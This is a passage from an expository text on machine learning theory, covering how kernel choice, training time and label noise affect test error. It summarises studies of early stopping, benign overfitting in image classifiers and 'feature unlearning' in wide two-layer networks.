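Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solved the case a = 1 exactly, with n/d held constant. The error does not tend to zero here, but one can still ask which training time minimises it. In their model, a fraction 1 − p of the training labels equal the sign of w·x for a random direction w, and the rest are random signs. The test error is the fraction of new inputs on which the predicted sign differs from the sign of w·x.

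The result depends on a single property of the kernel, the ratio of its higher-order part to its linear part:

h = (κ(1) − κ(0) − κ′(0)) / κ′(0).

Along an eigenvector of the matrix of u values with eigenvalue s, training for time t gives a new prediction the fraction

s(1 − e^(−t′(s+h))) / (s + h)

of the labels' component, where t′ is t in rescaled units. At the end of training this is s/(s + h), which is exactly the fraction that ridge regression with a linear kernel and a penalty of h would give. The nonlinear kernel fits every label, yet its predictions at new inputs behave as if it had a ridge penalty.

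The best size for that penalty is the ratio of noise to signal. A linear function can explain a share 2(1 − p)²/π of the variance of the labels. The rest acts as noise, partly because of the random labels and partly because the sign function is not linear. The best value of h is therefore

h* = π/(2(1 − p)²) − 1,

which is 1.45 when 20% of the labels are random. The Gaussian kernel κ(u) = e^(−η(1−u)) illustrates the three cases for this share of random labels:

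- If h is below h*, the built-in penalty is too weak. The test error eventually rises, so stopping early helps. This happens at η = 1, where h = 0.72.
- If h is above h*, the penalty is already too strong. The test error falls until interpolation, but another kernel would do better. This happens at η = 2, where h = 2.19.
- If h equals h*, interpolation gives the lowest test error over all kernels of this form and all training times. This happens at about η = 1.59.

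The boundary does not depend on n/d or on the size of the initial function. For the ReLU network with only the hidden layer trained, κ(0) = 0, κ′(0) = 1/4 and κ(1) = 1/2, so h = 1. Early stopping therefore helps only when more than 11.4% of the labels are random. If both layers are trained, with standard normal hidden weights and output weights of ±1, h is 0.68 and the threshold is 3.4%.

Even when early stopping helps, the benefit can be tiny. The table compares the test error at interpolation with the lowest test error that any kernel in the family reaches at any time. The difference is the most that early stopping could reduce the test error.

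| Kernel | n/d | Random labels | Error at interpolation | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, hidden layer trained, h = 1 | 10 | 20% | 12.09% | 12.08% |
| ReLU, hidden layer trained, h = 1 | 10 | 50% | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| Nearly linear, h = 0.1 | 1 | 20% | 33.9% | 30.9% |

Training too long noticeably increases error only for the nearly linear kernel, which has little capacity to fit random labels harmlessly. Ridge regression with this kernel can reach the lowest possible error if the user adds a penalty that makes up the difference between h and h*. Early stopping can come close but never reaches it, because its filter has the wrong shape.

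Simulations with the full Gaussian kernel and up to 4,000 input dimensions matched the predicted curves. The boundary also stays the same when some input directions vary more than others, if the variances stay bounded and the rule has no preferred direction. The theory does not cover rules that align with the input directions that vary most. Arora and colleagues found this kind of alignment between labels and kernel eigenvectors in MNIST and CIFAR, so the 11.4% threshold should not be applied directly to images.

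### Images with random labels

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also tested real networks. They trained on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles with fixed random labels. They measured test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs, and tracked how many automobiles the network classified according to their random labels. The models had about 1, 10 or 100 trained parameters per training image.

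The test error of a convolutional network with fixed random features and of a two-layer convolutional network fell and then rose as they learned the automobiles' random labels. The larger networks with four or more layers reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted the random label of every automobile, and the error barely rose afterwards. Training lasted 1,500 passes over the data with squared loss, without weight decay or data augmentation.

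The pattern held with cross-entropy loss, data augmentation and a decaying learning rate. It also held for residual networks with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images and with up to 80% random labels. When the random labels were on images of cats and dogs instead of automobiles, some deep networks trained with squared loss got visibly worse after their best point, though by less than the shallow ones did. All these experiments used small subsets of one dataset.

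Correct classification is also a weaker condition than interpolation. An output of 0.1 for a label of +1 has the right sign, but its squared error is 0.81. At the end of the 1,500 passes, the squared training loss of the deep networks was still positive and slowly falling. The experiments therefore show that these networks can fit the sign of every random label without harm, but not what happens at zero training loss.

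Lai and colleagues argued in 2023 that this distinction explains many reports of harmless overfitting. Experimenters usually stop when the network classifies all training examples correctly, which may happen long before the loss reaches zero. Lai and colleagues suggested that this moment is close to the best stopping time when the labels are mostly clean. To test this, they trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on 100 examples with three inputs and eight possible labels, and replaced 0%, 30% or 60% of the labels with random ones. With clean labels, the two times almost coincided, as did the corresponding test accuracies. Both gaps widened as the share of random labels grew, and the same happened with AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

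The deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová do not fit this explanation well. They learned all the random labels, which made up 20% of the training set, and then lost little accuracy during long further training. A fixed kernel can behave the same way. With Gaussian kernels on 3,072 of the images, training past the stopping time did clear harm at some bandwidths and almost none at others. But the bandwidths that gained little from early stopping did not always have the lowest test error. It is unknown whether training gives deep networks a kernel close to the best one.

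### Networks that learn features

A wide network can leave the kernel regime under the mean-field scaling, which multiplies the output by 1/M. Changing the output by about 1 requires a typical neuron to move by about 1, so the weights move a total distance of order √M. The neurons can turn towards directions that matter for the labels, whereas a fixed kernel cannot adapt to the labels.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed how such a network overfits. Their labels depend on one hidden direction of the input, plus noise, and their hidden weight vectors keep length 1. They let n and d grow together, and then let the width grow with n/(Md) held constant. They found three phases, in their units of time:

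1. Up to a time of order 1, the network learns the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together, and the gap between them is negligible.
2. Between times 1 and M, the training error falls slowly while the test error stays roughly constant. The output weights grow.
3. From a time of order M, the network fits the noise. The test error rises until it matches that of a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data.

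In the third phase the network loses the advantage it had gained by learning the direction, which the paper calls "feature unlearning". This harm begins late. With 10,000 neurons, overfitting starts at about 10,000 times the training time needed to learn the direction. Stopping anywhere between these times loses little, so the exact stopping time matters much less than in the kernel regime. The analysis assumes that the number of examples n grows with the number of neurons M, so the result does not show that widening a network on a fixed dataset delays overfitting. With n/(Md) = 0.3, as in the paper's main example, 10,000 neurons and an input dimension of 100 correspond to 300,000 examples.

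The calculation uses a method from statistical physics and replaces the training errors, as functions of the weights, with Gaussian random functions. Montanari and Urbani report that it describes real two-layer networks well, and they prove a lower bound on the time at which overfitting begins.

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, proved a similar result for classification with a two-layer ReLU convolutional network. Each input has two patches. One contains a fixed signal vector multiplied by the true class, +1 or −1, and the other contains random noise. Some training labels are flipped. In the first stage of training, the network learns the signal and assigns every training example to its true class, including those with flipped labels. Stopping at the end of this stage gives a low test error.

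In the second stage, the training loss tends to zero and the network memorises the noise patches of some flipped examples. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flipping probabilities, so at least 5% if 10% of the training labels in each class are flipped. Without flipped labels, the test error stays low throughout training.

The size of this harm depends on an unusual choice of test data, in which each test input contains a noise patch from the training set with some fresh noise added. A memorised patch can therefore reappear with the opposite class and cause an error. The input dimension in the theorem is at least of order n², so an entirely fresh noise patch would be nearly orthogonal to every memorised one and would have much less effect. The lower bound works in the same way as the one by Köhler and Krzyżak, where new inputs coincide with training inputs.

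Both analyses predict that shallow networks eventually do worse under label noise, which matches the results for the two-layer convolutional network in the image experiments. Neither explains why the larger and deeper networks did not get worse.
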